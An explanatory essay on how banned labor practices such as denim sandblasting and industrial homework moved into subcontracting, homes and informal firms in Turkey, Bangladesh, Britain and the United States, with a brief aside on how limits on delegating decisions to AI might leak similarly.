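# How banned labor practices moved into subcontracting, homework and informal work, and what this suggests for limits on AI

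## How a banned practice can carry on out of the law's reach

Governments have banned or restricted many labor practices, including night work, the employment of young children and processes that fill workshops with harmful dust. Some of these practices ended, but others continued, wholly or partly, in places the law did not cover or inspectors seldom visited. This shift is called leakage, a term economists also use for pollution that moves abroad when one group of countries limits it.

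The sandblasting of jeans is a recent example. Workers fire sand at new denim from a compressed-air gun to make it look worn. The sand is often more than 90 percent crystalline silica, and the dust causes silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Britain banned silica sand for most blast cleaning in 1950, and other European countries followed in 1966. Garment sandblasting later became established in Turkey, often in small, badly ventilated workshops that employed very young men. *Silicosis history* (Kurt Kayserili and Akgün, 2026), a review of the disease since antiquity, reports that a study published in 2008 found silicosis in 53 percent of former sandblasters, that Turkey prohibited the use of silica in 2009, and that the work then reappeared in countries with looser rules, notably Bangladesh.

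Three years after Turkey banned the sandblasting of denim, *Deadly Denim* (Iqbal, Guggenberger and Alam, 2012) described Bangladeshi factories where workers still blasted jeans by hand, often at night to hide it from auditors. By then many clothing brands had announced that they no longer accepted sandblasted denim. The researchers surveyed 73 workers in seven factories and spoke to workers in two more. Because the researchers worked for a campaign against sandblasting and the nine factories were not a random sample, the report is good evidence that the practice continued but not of how widespread it was. Not all of the blasting had moved there from Turkey, since Bangladesh already had sandblasting units before 2009.

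### Where the work goes

A firm that can no longer legally use a practice on its own premises can send the work to a subcontractor, to people's homes, to an informal firm or to another country. A subcontractor is another workshop that takes over part of an order. Subcontracting is unauthorized when a supplier passes the order on without the buyer's consent. Industrial homework is paid production in the worker's home for a firm or its agent, usually at piece rates. An outworker does such homework or works in a small shop on materials that a larger firm gives out. The informal sector consists of firms and workers that are not registered with the state and that labor inspectors in practice do not reach.

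These destinations overlap, because a subcontractor abroad may also be unregistered. One ban can also push work toward several of them at once. Kurt Kayserili and Akgün stress the move from Turkey to Bangladesh, while the trade magazine EHS Today, in *Fashion Kills*, reported that after 2009 the work went to hundreds of illegal sweatshops. In Bangladesh, Iqbal and colleagues thought hand blasting was even more common in small subcontracting workshops, although all nine factories they studied were large. Homes hardly feature in accounts of denim blasting, presumably because the work needs a compressor and a spray gun. Stitching moves into homes more easily because it needs only a needle or a sewing machine.

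### Coverage gaps, evasion and work that was outside all along

Finding a banned practice in a back-street workshop does not by itself show leakage. The workshop may be there because the law exempts it or because its owner is hiding illegal work, or it may have been doing the same work for decades before anyone considered a ban.

A coverage gap is a place, firm size or kind of worker that the law does not cover, so moving a banned practice there is legal. Evasion is continuing the practice illegally where inspectors are unlikely to find it. Kanbur and Keen (2015), in *Rethinking informality*, illustrate the difference with a law that makes every firm with ten or more workers register and provide certain benefits. A firm with 15 workers that does not register is an evader. A firm that would have hired 11 people but stops at nine is what they call an avoider, which uses a coverage gap. A firm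 that would have had fewer than nine workers with or without the law is an outsider.

India's Factories Act of 1948, which is close to this example, requires manufacturers to register if they have ten workers and use electric power, or 20 workers without it. In *Regulation and Non-Compliance*, Chatterjee and Kanbur (2014) counted evaders using a national survey of unregistered enterprises. The survey records how many people each enterprise employs, so any with ten or more workers should, with few exceptions, have registered. They used the number of firms with exactly nine workers as an upper limit on how many had shrunk to avoid the law, reasoning that such firms would shrink no further than they had to.

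| Manufacturing firms in India, 2009–11 | Firms | Workers | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 143,452 | 11.5 million | 24.8% |
| Unregistered, ten or more workers (evaders) | 256,993 | 4.5 million | 9.8% |
| Unregistered, nine workers (avoiders, at most) | 67,249 | 0.6 million | 1.3% |
| Unregistered, fewer than nine workers (outsiders) | 16.9 million | 29.7 million | 64.1% |

Three quarters of the workers were in unregistered firms. On these figures, the Act did not drive most of them there, because it had never affected their firms. Among the firms it did affect, breaking the law was far more common than arranging to fall outside it.

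However, the estimate of avoidance counts only firms that shrink to nine workers, so it misses avoidance through subcontracting. If a factory closed its sewing room and gave the sewing out to 50 households, such a survey would count them as 50 tiny outsiders, even though the law caused the move. Avoiders could therefore account for more than 1.3 percent of workers. A firm that never registered and never changed what it did also counts as an evader, but it has broken the law without moving any work.

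A government's options depend on which of these it faces. Lawmakers can close a coverage gap by redrafting the law, but not by adding inspectors. Evasion calls for inspectors and penalties. Kanbur and Keen point out that the remedies also interact. Stricter enforcement reduces the total number of firms outside the rules, but partly by turning evaders into avoiders, who escape legally.

Work that moves beyond the reach of one rule can still break another. Bangladesh had no ban on sandblasting like Turkey's in 2012, and a factory there that took over Turkish orders broke no Turkish law. But if it sandblasted jeans at night for a brand that had forbidden the practice, it broke the brand's rule.

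### The firm's comparison of costs

Economists who study compliance usually start from the assumption that a firm breaks a rule when doing so is cheaper on average than obeying it. Applied to work that can move, the assumption gives a simple test. Work moves out if

outside cost + moving cost + (chance of detection × penalty) < cost of complying

with every amount reckoned per unit of output. Moving cost covers transport, spoiled goods, delay and the trouble of supervising people in another building.

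Suppose a garment costs a firm 10 to make in compliance with the law. An outside workshop makes it for 7, transport and spoilage add 1, and the penalty if inspectors catch the firm is 15. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the outside route costs 7 + 1 + 1.5 = 9.5, so the firm sends the work out. With a 20 percent chance, it costs 7 + 1 + 3 = 11, so the firm keeps the work in-house. The two routes cost the same when the chance is 2 in 15, or about 13 percent. A modest change in inspection can therefore shift a whole trade if the chance of detection is already near that point, but will do nothing if it is far away. Doubling the penalty to 30 would halve the break-even chance to under 7 percent.

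When the law doesn't cover outside work, the chance of detection no longer matters. Moving the work is legal and carries no penalty, so a garment made outside costs 8, and the work leaves no matter how many inspectors there are. Only a higher moving cost, a cheaper way to comply or a change in the law's coverage can then keep the work from leaving.

Denim factories had reasons to keep sandblasting after it was banned. Workers told Iqbal and colleagues that one person could finish 20 to 30 pieces an hour by sanding them by hand, the safer method, and 35 to 60 with a sand gun. Hand sanding therefore took nearly twice the labor per pair. Laser machines were another alternative, but they cost $60,000 each. A factory caught sandblasting could lose a buyer's orders, but the chance of detection was small, since none of the workers had heard of an audit that looked for it. Factories could reduce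 that chance further by using local sand, because metal detectors can reveal blasting with the metal-rich sand imported from China but not with local sand. Local sand is also cheaper, but it contains more silica, which makes blasting with it more dangerous for the worker.

The chance of detection also depends on firm size. In the Indian data, only about 15 percent of firms with 10 to 19 workers had registered, compared with nearly all firms with more than 500. That pattern fits a model in which large firms are easier to catch, although Chatterjee and Kanbur could not test whether detection caused it. If it did, splitting an order among many small shops lowers the chance of detection even when the number of inspectors stays the same.

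Penalties can be too low to make compliance cheaper than breaking the law. Stansbury (2024), in *Incentives to comply with the minimum wage in the US and UK*, found that employers caught underpaying workers often pay little more than they saved. A typical American firm would have to expect a 47 to 83 percent chance of detection by the Department of Labor before compliance became cheaper. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, explains that the upper figure is 1 divided by 1.205, because the average first-time violator pays $1.205 for each dollar of back wages owed. Stansbury found that the actual chance of detection is substantially lower for many firms.

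An employer can evade the minimum wage without moving the work, so this case isolates the detection term in the formula. Some firms may obey even when they are unlikely to be caught. The formula describes an owner who cares only about average cost and knows the odds, but real owners may fear disgrace, overestimate how likely inspectors are to catch them, or prefer to obey. The formula is most useful for predicting which way work will tend to move when a penalty rises or transport gets cheaper.

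### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the amount of a banned practice that reappears outside the ban's reach, divided by the amount the ban removes within it. This follows the definition for carbon emissions given by the IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. If a ban removes 1,000 jobs from the factories it covers and causes 400 jobs of the same kind to reappear elsewhere, the leakage rate is 40 percent, and the practice has shrunk by 600 jobs.

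A ban still reduces the total amount of a practice when the leakage rate is 40 or even 90 percent, though people often speak as if any leakage meant failure. Only a rate above 100 percent means that the ban increased the practice. Climate economists have modeled leakage for decades. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker 2005) presents a model in which so much heavy industry relocates that the rate reaches 130 percent and emission limits in rich countries raise the world total. The result depends on assuming that large plants have a cost advantage and that buyers do not care whose product they get. Two other models that the IPCC reviewed put leakage near 10 percent. The panel thought the very high figures unlikely in practice, and among the reasons it reported were transport costs, local market conditions and incomplete information, all of which belong under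 moving cost in the firm's comparison. These figures do not measure how much labor moves. A child labor ban could also push the rate past 100 percent by lowering children's wages, which may lead poor families to send more children to work. Some economists argue that this happened under India's 1986 law.

A rate counted in jobs also doesn't measure how badly each worker is harmed. In the example of the 400 jobs, if the dust in the outside workshops does three times as much damage per worker as it did in the old factories, the total damage rises by a fifth even though the practice has shrunk by 600 jobs.

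### Why leakage is hard to measure

Kurt Kayserili and Akgün give no leakage rate for denim, and nobody collected the figures needed to calculate one. The number of jobs that reappear outside the law's reach is the harder figure to get, because statisticians also tend to miss work that has moved to avoid inspection. Global estimates of silicosis rely on death certificates and registered cases. Kurt Kayserili and Akgün observe that such records almost certainly miss the informal workers to whom a banned process tends to pass.

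Asking people directly is also unreliable. Workers in Bangladesh feared dismissal or a beating if they talked, and some factories stitched on the brand's logo only after sandblasting, so the workers could not say whose jeans they had handled. In surveys of child labor, parents and children give very different answers, and there is usually no way to tell who is right. Lichand and Wolf (2025), in *Measuring Child Labor*, tried to get around this in Côte d'Ivoire with data from a cocoa certifier, and few studies of banned work have data as good. The certifier uses aerial photographs to pick remote communities, where officials and charities have typically not yet taught parents which answer is expected, and sends staff there during the harvest, when they can see children working.

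Jobs that disappear within the law's reach are easier to count, but the ban may not be why they disappeared. Bans tend to arrive when other things are changing. Lasers, ozone and enzyme washes can now fade denim without silica. Fashions and demand also change. As families grow richer, they take their children out of work whether or not a law requires it.

These changes can bias the leakage rate in different directions. In the example above, suppose that lasers would have replaced 300 of the 1,000 factory jobs anyway. The ban then removed only 700 jobs, and with 400 reappearing outside, the leakage rate is 57 percent instead of 40. If growing demand for jeans would also have created 200 of those 400 outside jobs without the ban, the rate falls to 29 percent. If inspectors then discover another 300 jobs that the ban had driven into hiding, it rises to 71 percent. Before-and-after counts alone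 cannot separate the ban's effect from other changes, so a careful study also needs a comparison over the same years with a similar trade, district or age group that the ban did not touch.

The same question arises for limits on delegation to AI, which means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. A firm under such a limit may be able to buy the decision from a vendor, or leave it to a contractor or to a company in another country. The cost of moving keeps much physical work in place, but software is cheap to move, so cost may do little to keep these decisions where the limit applies.

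## British workshops and homework after the Factory Acts, 1833 to 1916

British factory law began in textile mills and took most of a century to reach women who sewed trousers at home. The Factory Act of 1833 limited the hours of children and teenagers in mills powered by steam or water, and it created the first government inspectors. Later Acts extended the limits to women and cut the working day to about ten hours.

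A mill owner who disliked these limits had few places to send the work, because spinning machines needed an engine to drive them. Some owners tried to evade the limits inside the mill by staggering the shifts of women and teenagers across a long day, so that an inspector could not tell how long any one person had worked, until an Act of 1850 set a common working day. The law eventually worked in cotton. In his preface to *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911), the reformer Sidney Webb wrote that common rules guarded spinning so well that no single mill owner could go far in degrading conditions. He added that Lancashire's mills still led the world in technical efficiency.

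### From mills to family workrooms

Sewing needed no engine, and factory law did not cover it for a long time. In the 1860s a government inquiry, the Children's Employment Commission, looked at trades outside the textile Acts and found some of the worst conditions in the smallest workplaces. Women who made shirts at home often worked from five in the morning until eight at night. In the hosiery trade, some mothers pinned small children to their knees to keep them stitching late in the evening, and one child of five and a half had already been stitching for two years.

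The commissioners warned against regulating only large employers. In Birmingham's metal trades, they said, a law that controlled factories but not workshops would "put a premium on the abuses" in the workshops. In the sewing trades, they could find no fair line between large and small firms. They wanted factory inspectors to supervise both, or local sanitary authorities to supervise the small firms if inspectors cost too much.

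The Factory Acts Extension Act of 1867 applied the full factory rules to any manufacturing workplace with 50 or more people, and to some named trades, such as glass and printing, whatever the size of the workplace. The original bill had set the threshold at 100. Smaller workplaces in other trades came under the Workshops Regulation Act of the same year, which had looser rules and left supervision to the local authorities. As Hutchins and Harrison record, those authorities failed to inspect, and the factory inspectors took over the job in 1871.

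The Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 covered factories and workshops in one statute and distinguished them mainly by whether they used mechanical power, rather than by how many people worked there. It made special exceptions for domestic workshops, which were homes where only the resident family worked, without mechanical power. The law set no limit on the hours an adult woman could work there.

| Law | Whom it covered | What it left cheap for an employer |
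|---|---|---|
| Factory Act 1833 | Children and teenagers in powered textile mills | Long hours in every other trade, and in homes |
| Factory Acts Extension Act 1867 | Workplaces with 50 or more people, and some named trades of any size | Keeping each workplace below 50 |
| Workshops Regulation Act 1867 | Smaller workplaces, under looser rules | Using small shops where the local authority did not inspect |
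| Factory and Workshop Act 1878 | Factories and workshops, with exceptions for family workrooms | Giving work out to women at home |
| Trade Boards Act 1909 | Pay in selected trades, at home and in factories | Buying from a subcontractor, who alone answered for underpayment |

A hypothetical London clothing wholesaler with 60 women sewing on his premises shows how the gap in coverage moved from small workplaces to homes. Factory law did not limit the women's hours until 1867, and even then he could escape the full rules by sending 11 of them home with their work. After the 1878 Act took effect, reducing the head count no longer helped him much, because inspectors now visited workshops too. But a woman finishing trousers in her own room could legally sew past midnight to meet his deadline, and he had no duty to know where the room was.

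### Did the law push London clothing into homes?

In *Sweated Industries and Sweated Labour*, the historian James Schmiechen argues that the Workshop Act of 1867 encouraged "sweating", the Victorian word for very low pay, long hours and bad workplaces, above all in clothing. According to a review by Kinnear (1985), Schmiechen's argument is that the Act did this "quite unwittingly", because its requirements were too strict for employers to follow and work moved from the regulated factories and workshops to places nobody watched.

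Schmiechen also describes the 1867 Act as unenforced, which is hard to reconcile with this account, because an employer has no reason to move work to avoid a rule that nobody enforces. The argument makes more sense if enforcement was uneven. Factory inspectors were responsible for large establishments from the start, while local authorities neglected the small ones until 1871, so a clothier could gain by moving work from a large workroom to a small one. When inspectors took over the workshops, the home became the next place to avoid inspection.

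Even so, the law cannot have created outwork in clothing, because the shirtmakers who sewed from five until eight were doing so before 1867. Many of them were what Kanbur and Keen call outsiders, whom the law had never covered. Schmiechen can claim only that the law increased the number of outworkers. He thinks the census and the inspectors' reports missed many of the widows and married women who sewed at home. Without a reliable count, nobody can test his claim or calculate a leakage rate for London clothing in these years.

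Schmiechen also names other causes, including the sewing machine, competition from abroad and the provinces, the decline of apprenticeship, and a surplus of labor. Kinnear mainly criticizes Schmiechen for not saying how much each cause mattered. Some of these causes can be checked against reports from the time.

The sewing machine made many skilled jobs obsolete. It worked as well in a bedroom as in a factory, so it could have either moved needlework into factories or kept it in homes. In 1864 the Children's Employment Commission expected the machine to revolutionize needlework, and steam-driven clothing factories already existed. But one witness told the commissioners that the spread of steam power would depend on the price and supply of "outdoor labour", since many kinds of hand sewing were still cheaper than machine work. Nearly fifty years later, Hutchins and Harrison noted that the revolution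 had hardly come. If the witness was right, the low price of women's labor determined where the machines were used.

That price varied from place to place, which allows a rough test. De Vesselitsky (1916), in *The Homeworker and Her Outlook*, found tailoring homework mainly in southern England. It was common in East London, where thousands of men had only casual work around the docks, and in East Anglia, where men's wages were very low and women had few other jobs. It was much rarer in Yorkshire and Lancashire, where women could work in textile mills. The same Factory Acts applied in all these places. The law alone therefore cannot explain why homework flourished in Stepney and not in Leeds, although it may still have enlarged homework wherever poor women were plentiful. (The pattern dates from about 1913, so it is weaker evidence for the 1870s.)

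Immigration is a weaker explanation. Jewish immigrants from the Russian Empire began to arrive in large numbers only in the 1880s, after the growth that Schmiechen attributes to the 1867 Act. Beatrice Webb, who had studied East London's trades at first hand, pointed out that sweating was just as bad in chain and nail making, where no immigrants worked. In clothing, Jewish workers competed only in some branches of tailoring and bootmaking. She estimated that there were thousands of Jewish workers and hundreds of thousands of low-paid women.

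Employers had a financial reason to use homeworkers with or without a factory law. De Vesselitsky explains that an employer who gave work out did not have to pay for a workroom's rent, local taxes, lighting and heating. Tailoresses also supplied their own thread and soap, and often their own sewing machines, while boxmakers bought their own glue and string.

Seasonal demand also gave employers a reason to send work out, since a factory large enough for the busy months would stand half idle for the rest of the year. This cause is hard to separate from the law, because a factory could also meet a rush by keeping its staff late, which the Factory Acts restricted. Employers told investigators that they gave work out because traders wanted quick delivery, and at home a woman could sew all night. The law probably did move work into homes, by making them the only legal place for long overtime. London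 would have had a great deal of homework without the Acts, and the evidence doesn't show how much the Acts added.

### Making the giver-out of work responsible

A House of Lords committee investigated sweating from 1888 to 1890. Many people blamed the middleman, who took garments from a wholesaler and passed them on to homeworkers at a lower price. The committee defined sweating by unusually low wages, excessive hours and insanitary workplaces, not by any particular way of organizing or paying for work. Beatrice Webb (1892), in *How to Do Away with the Sweating System*, considered this definition almost the only result of the inquiry.

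Her own research supported it. She found that small contractors in the coat trade worked as hard as the people they employed and frequently earned less than their own machinists. In shirts, ties and children's suits, the middleman was disappearing as wholesalers began to open their own shops for giving out work, but this did not benefit the workers. A middleman might have received twelve pence for a garment, paid ten to the woman who made it and kept two. The wholesalers still paid ten pence and kept the other two.

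Webb blamed homework itself. A mill owner was accountable to the state for his workers' hours and the condition of his building, but a wholesaler who sent the same kind of work to a hundred bedrooms was accountable for neither. Opponents of stricter factory rules were already arguing that such rules would drive work into homes. Webb concluded instead that the law had to follow the work there.

The first measure, a clause in the Factory Act of 1891, required employers to list the names and addresses of people to whom they gave out work. It was modeled on a law in the Australian colony of Victoria and, according to Webb, was the only recommendation of the Lords committee that became law. Inspectors could use the list to find outworkers, but an employer who kept an accurate list could still send work to a damp cellar without penalty.

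Webb wanted to make the giver-out of work responsible for conditions where the work was done. As a minimum, she recommended an 1891 bill by Sydney Buxton, a member of Parliament. Under the bill, an inspector who found an insanitary workroom could notify every firm whose goods were in it. If the room was still unfit after three weeks, any firm that kept sending work there risked a fine of up to £5. The landlord would share responsibility for the premises. Webb wanted to go further and make the giver-out responsible for the hours and ages of the women and children who did the work, as a mill owner was.

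She expected this to end most homework, because wholesalers would find it cheaper to build factories than to pay "an army of private inspectors" to check thousands of homes. She doubted that prices would rise much, since factory work was better and used more machinery. She offered no figures for this, and she was speaking to a congress of co-operative societies whose political support she wanted.

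Parliament did not adopt Buxton's scheme. A factory bill of 1895 again proposed to hold the giver-out responsible. According to Webb's *Women and the Factory Acts*, factory inspectors and the organizations of the working women affected supported the bill, while most employers and many leading campaigners for women's suffrage opposed it. The suffrage campaigners objected on principle to laws that restricted women's work, though Webb noted with some irritation that the clause on giving out work treated men and women alike. Many of the bill's most important clauses did not become law, and Webb judged that the resulting Act did nothing effective against sweating.

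### One minimum rate for home and factory

Parliament next tried regulating pay instead of premises. A parliamentary committee on homework recommended minimum rates for homeworkers in 1908, after an exhibition of sweated goods had shocked the public. The Trade Boards Act of 1909 also covered factory workers in the same trades. In each trade a board of employers, workers and appointed members set the minimum. The first four trades were tailoring, cardboard boxmaking, chainmaking and the finishing of machine-made lace.

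It mattered that the Act covered both factories and homes, because a minimum rate for factories alone would have rewarded employers for sending work out, while one that applied only to homework would have put homeworkers out of work. Under the Act, an employer who gave out trousers to homeworkers owed, at least on paper, the same hourly rate as one who kept the work inside, though he still saved on rent and heating.

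But homeworkers were paid by the piece, and inspectors could not see how long each piece took. The tailoring board gave up trying to fix piece rates, and the boxmaking board fixed them only for matchboxes at three London firms. For other piecework in these trades, employers had to pay enough per piece for an "ordinary" worker to earn the hourly minimum, which was 3¼ pence for women in tailoring and 3 pence in boxmaking. The boards assumed as a rough guide that 20 percent of tailoring workers and 15 percent of boxmakers would be too slow to earn the minimum.

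De Vesselitsky wanted to find out what homeworkers had gained. Between May 1913 and the autumn of 1914, the investigators visited 877 tailoresses, mostly in Stepney, and 330 boxmakers in and around Bethnal Green and Hackney, many of them more than once. They asked about earnings, changes in piece rates, the amount of work and the household's other income. The women were not a random sample. Nobody had interviewed them before the Act, so the findings depend on their memories. De Vesselitsky acknowledged that homeworkers' statements about earnings were notoriously unreliable and said she had taken pains to check them.

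| Homeworkers in East London, 1913–14 | Tailoresses | Boxmakers |
|---|---|---|
| All or some piece rates raised because of the Act | 134 of 554 (24%) | 189 of 333 (57%) |
| Unable to earn the hourly minimum | 54% | 42% |
| Unable to earn it though trained, able-bodied and under 45 | 25 of 121 (21%) | 43 of 151 (28%) |
| Over 45 years old | 43% | 33% |

Boxmakers were more than twice as likely as tailoresses to have had a raise. The poorest boxmakers, who made common matchboxes, had all received one, and one firm's new rates were 20 to 33 percent above the old. They were often delighted, though only 6 out of 33 could earn 3 pence an hour so far. Tailoresses were more skeptical. One said of the Act, "It's good enough, but where is it?"

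De Vesselitsky thought the main reason for the difference was that responsibility was easier to trace in boxmaking. A boxmaker nearly always got her cardboard directly from the workshop that had cut it. A tailoress often worked for a middlewoman, who worked for a contractor, who worked for a wholesaler. The authorities interpreted the Act as holding liable only the person who dealt directly with the worker, and that person might be nearly as poor as the woman she underpaid. In the first London prosecution under the tailoring rates, the court learned that the accused subcontractor would have made 4 shillings and 4 pence a week if she had paid the minimum. A worker paid the minimum earned about 13 shillings and 6 pence for a 50-hour week.

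The comparison is suggestive, but the trades differed in other ways. Tailoresses were older and less often trained, and boxes are easier to price than trousers. Some tailoresses got no raise because they already earned more than the minimum. Among trained, able-bodied women under 45, boxmakers were slightly more likely to fall short of their minimum, so more remained to be done in boxmaking than the number of raises suggests.

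### Where the work went after 1909

In boxmaking, work moved into the factory. London firms that reported to the trade board employed 1,664 homeworkers in March 1912 and 1,179 two years later, while their indoor staff grew from 6,282 to 6,744. Most of the fall in homeworkers came in the first six months, and another possible cause was the National Insurance Act, which took effect at about the same time. The Act made employers pay contributions for their workers, and some boxmaking firms dismissed women who could not earn ten shillings a week. When the rules changed so that contributions depended on the amount of work instead of the number of workers, firms took some of the women back.

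De Vesselitsky found only 10 women in tailoring, out of about 600, who had certainly lost their work because of the Trade Boards Act. But of the 395 tailoresses who answered a question about how much work they got, 156 were getting less than before and 19 were getting more. Among women whose rates had risen, 33 percent reported less work, compared with 42 percent of those whose rates had not changed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if higher pay had caused the losses. The women said that employers had made indoor workers sew faster so that they could earn the minimum at the old piece rates. By their account, the factories then produced more and had less work to give out to homeworkers.

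Larger tailoring firms also began to deal less with individual homeworkers and more with subcontractors. A wholesaler who did this could keep underpaying for the work without risking prosecution. The shift had started before the 1909 Act, when employers used subcontractors to escape trade union wages, and De Vesselitsky had no figures for how much the Act added to it. Her borough counts of homeworkers could not be used to measure this, because some employers had moved names from the list of workers to the list of contractors to save on insurance stamps. If she was right about the cause, some of the work moved only on paper, since the same women might go on sewing trousers in the same rooms for a different legal employer.

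Employers could evade the minimum rates even more easily. De Vesselitsky described how a firm with 10 finishers indoors and 100 at home could choose 10 very fast women for the workshop and use their earnings to show that its piece rates were adequate, while the 100 at home might earn half the minimum. The few inspectors usually visited homeworkers only after a complaint, which the poorest women were afraid to make. If an inspector found an underpaid woman, the employer could say that she was too old or too slow to count as an ordinary worker. Firms that obeyed lost orders to firms that did not, and some that had raised their rates lowered them again.

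De Vesselitsky proposed fixing the price that the wholesaler paid to the subcontractor, so that it would cover the minimum for the workers at the end of the chain. If that proved impossible, she wanted the Act amended to make the original employer responsible for everyone who worked on his goods, an early version of what is now called chain liability. She also asked for more inspectors, but thought it kinder not to increase inspection unless something protected homeworkers from a sudden loss of work.

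Schmiechen views the trade boards more favorably. He credits them with raising wages before and during the First World War and with slowing the fall in wages in the early 1920s. His account is compatible with De Vesselitsky's, because his covers a longer period and the trades as a whole, and De Vesselitsky agreed that indoor workers had gained a great deal.

De Vesselitsky opposed abolishing homework while so many men had only casual jobs, because their wives would still need the money and the same trouble would reappear in some other form. She had seen the authorities ban homework on army clothing, relax the ban when war broke out in 1914 and reimpose it some months later. Some homeworkers went into the factories to look for better work, but she called the ban a severe blow to those who were too slow or too tied to their homes to follow.

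## American bans on industrial homework, 1884 to 1989

By 1909 British law had adopted minimum rates of pay for homeworkers. American reformers more often tried to ban homework altogether, beginning with cigar making.

In the 1870s many New York cigars were made in tenements, crowded apartment houses where immigrant families, mostly from Bohemia, rolled tobacco in the rooms they slept in. The historian Furner, in *The Jacobs Era in U.S. Labor Standards Law and Regulation, 1885-1898*, reports that workers typically earned $2 per thousand cigars in a tenement and $4 to $5 in a factory. In one building that the cigar makers' union investigated, people worked from six in the morning until ten at night or later, and a family with two workers made 2,800 cigars a week for $4.25 to $6. Skinner (1936), in *Industrial Home Work Under the National Recovery Administration*, a report for the federal Children's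 Bureau, writes that employers had moved the work out of large shops after a decade of labor disputes because they wanted more docile workers. The shift to homes therefore came before any ban and had more to do with unions than with the law.

The union first asked Congress to tax tenement cigars out of existence, then lobbied New York State for a ban. Manufacturers warned that much of the trade would leave the state, but the union predicted that the trade would grow, because many dealers were refusing New York cigars for fear of getting tenement ones. The legislature passed a ban in 1883 and again in 1884.

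The 1884 Act criminalized making cigars on any floor of a tenement house where somebody lived. A building counted as a tenement house only if more than three families lived and cooked there separately. The Act applied only in cities of more than 500,000 people, which meant New York and Brooklyn, and it exempted a first floor with a cigar store. An employer could have legally moved the work to a three-family house or to any smaller city.

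Nobody found out how many would have done so, because the state's highest court struck the law down in January 1885 in *In re Jacobs* (98 N.Y. 98). Two days after the Act passed, police had arrested a cigar maker named Jacobs, who was preparing tobacco in the apartment he shared with his wife and two children. The judges held that the Act deprived him of liberty and property without due process, and that it had nothing to do with public health, the purpose stated in its title. They reasoned that if cigar making endangered the other tenants, the legislature would not have permitted it in a house with three large families, or in every city of half a million people or fewer. Closing these gaps in coverage might not have saved the Act, however, since the judges also saw no danger to the public in making cigars anywhere.

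### Licenses that stopped at the state line

For nearly thirty years after *Jacobs*, no state banned families from working in their own homes, and states licensed the work instead. By 1904, twelve had laws that required employers to get permits and keep registers of their homeworkers, or required inspectors to check homes for infectious disease and sufficient air space. In 1913 New York again tried bans, this time on making food, dolls, dolls' clothes and children's clothes in tenements, and state appeal judges now accepted them as health measures. Even in the 1930s, most state laws did little about homeworkers' pay or hours.

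Inspectors had too many homes to visit and too many small employers to track. *Industrial Home Work* (Brown 1930), a bulletin of the federal Women's Bureau, gives figures for the two states with the best records. New York found more than 21,500 people doing homework in licensed houses in the year to June 1927. Pennsylvania had 1,161 licensed employers that autumn, and three quarters of them had fewer than 25 homeworkers each. Many employers used homework to get through busy seasons, as London clothiers had, so the firms and the workers changed constantly.

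Firms could also send work out of state. If a New York firm sent tags to a family in Pennsylvania to be strung, New York's inspectors had no power in the family's home and Pennsylvania's law did not bind the firm, even if both states regulated homework. Skinner reported in 1936 that city firms were sending more and more homework to agricultural states, which had not yet seen a need for a law.

She gave no figures for this traffic, and probably nobody had them. In 1926 a committee of labor officials asked the states how much homework crossed their borders, and only a very few could provide any information. Officials' accounts make it clear enough which way the work moved, but the amount is unknown.

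Some states later tried to stop out-of-state employers from sending homework to their residents. *State Labor Laws for Women with Wartime Modifications* (Buchanan, 1945) records that Connecticut allowed homework only for employers located in the state and let its labor commissioner seize materials sent into the state for processing in homes. Iowa and Maine, where federal investigators had found homeworkers ten years earlier, still had no homework law at the end of 1944.

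### National rules for whole industries

In 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. Under a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), each industry drew up a code with national minimum wages and maximum hours. Manufacturers who had to pay code wages in their factories did not want competitors to undercut them with homework. At the time of Skinner's first study, in 1934, 107 codes had provisions on homework, and 90 of these abolished it, immediately or by a set date. Firms could no longer avoid a ban by sending the work to another state, because the code applied there too.

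Most other codes defined an employee broadly enough to include homeworkers, which in principle entitled them to factory wages. Between June and October 1934, investigators for Skinner's first study interviewed 1,473 families in 28 industries where homework was still legal. More than half of the main homeworkers had earned less than 10 cents an hour in the previous week, and only 5 percent had earned the usual code minimum of 35 cents.

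The lace industry had made the greatest effort. The body that administered its code set piece rates meant to yield the hourly minimum and introduced records and reports to check them. About a tenth of lace homeworkers earned the intended amount, while a third earned less than half of it. Almost a fifth of those who gave their hours had worked 50 or more that week. The rates were too low for the time the work took, and the checks led to a great deal of false reporting. Britain's trade boards had met the same difficulty in East London, where inspectors could not see how long a piece took.

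Where codes banned homework, investigators had trouble finding any in streets where they had once seen whole families doing it. This suggests that homework fell sharply, though the evidence is investigators' impressions rather than a count. Some employers broke the bans. The Women's Bureau (1935) separately listed homework that codes prohibited "but some plants not complying".

### Five industries after a ban

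The Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act on May 27, 1935, ending all its codes. Investigators from the Women's Bureau and the Children's Bureau had been planning to study the homework bans, and they went ahead that summer. *Prohibition of Industrial Home Work in Selected Industries* (Skinner, 1938) reports the results and is the best American evidence on where homework went when a national rule prohibited it.

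The investigators interviewed 117 manufacturers and contractors in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, and visited 505 families chosen at random from those firms' lists of homeworkers. They looked for firms that had depended on homework, so nearly all had employed at least ten homeworkers in men's clothing or at least five in the other industries. This left out the smallest employers, which would have been the hardest to catch breaking a ban. In Pennsylvania in 1927, 38.5 percent of licensed homework employers had fewer than five homeworkers.

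The bans had been in force for different lengths of time. Homework had been illegal in men's clothing and jewelry since December 1933, about 17 months. Artificial-flower makers had to halve the number of homeworkers they used by January 1934 and stop using them entirely that May. The ban in neckwear took effect in June. Tag makers, who strung shipping and price tags, won several delays and did not have to stop until January 1935.

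Ninety-three of the 117 firms brought at least some of their homeworkers inside. Three others absorbed the work without adding staff, and four gave it to contractors who opened shops of their own. The remaining 17 had dropped the product, gone out of business, moved production abroad, obtained exemptions for all their homeworkers or broken the code. The table covers the 108 firms that gave full numbers.

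| Industry | Homeworkers before the ban | Factory workers on the same operations afterwards | Percent | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 2,301 | 2,153 | 93.6 | A strong union helped enforce the ban |
| Men's neckwear | 834 | 435 | 52.2 | Exemption certificates and violations |
| Tags | 518 | 248 | 47.9 | Machines replaced hand stringing |
| Artificial flowers | 471 | 168 | 35.7 | Open violations and certificates |
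| Jewelry | 1,228 | 90 | 7.3 | Demand for cheap jewelry collapsed |
| All five | 5,352 | 3,094 | 57.8 | |

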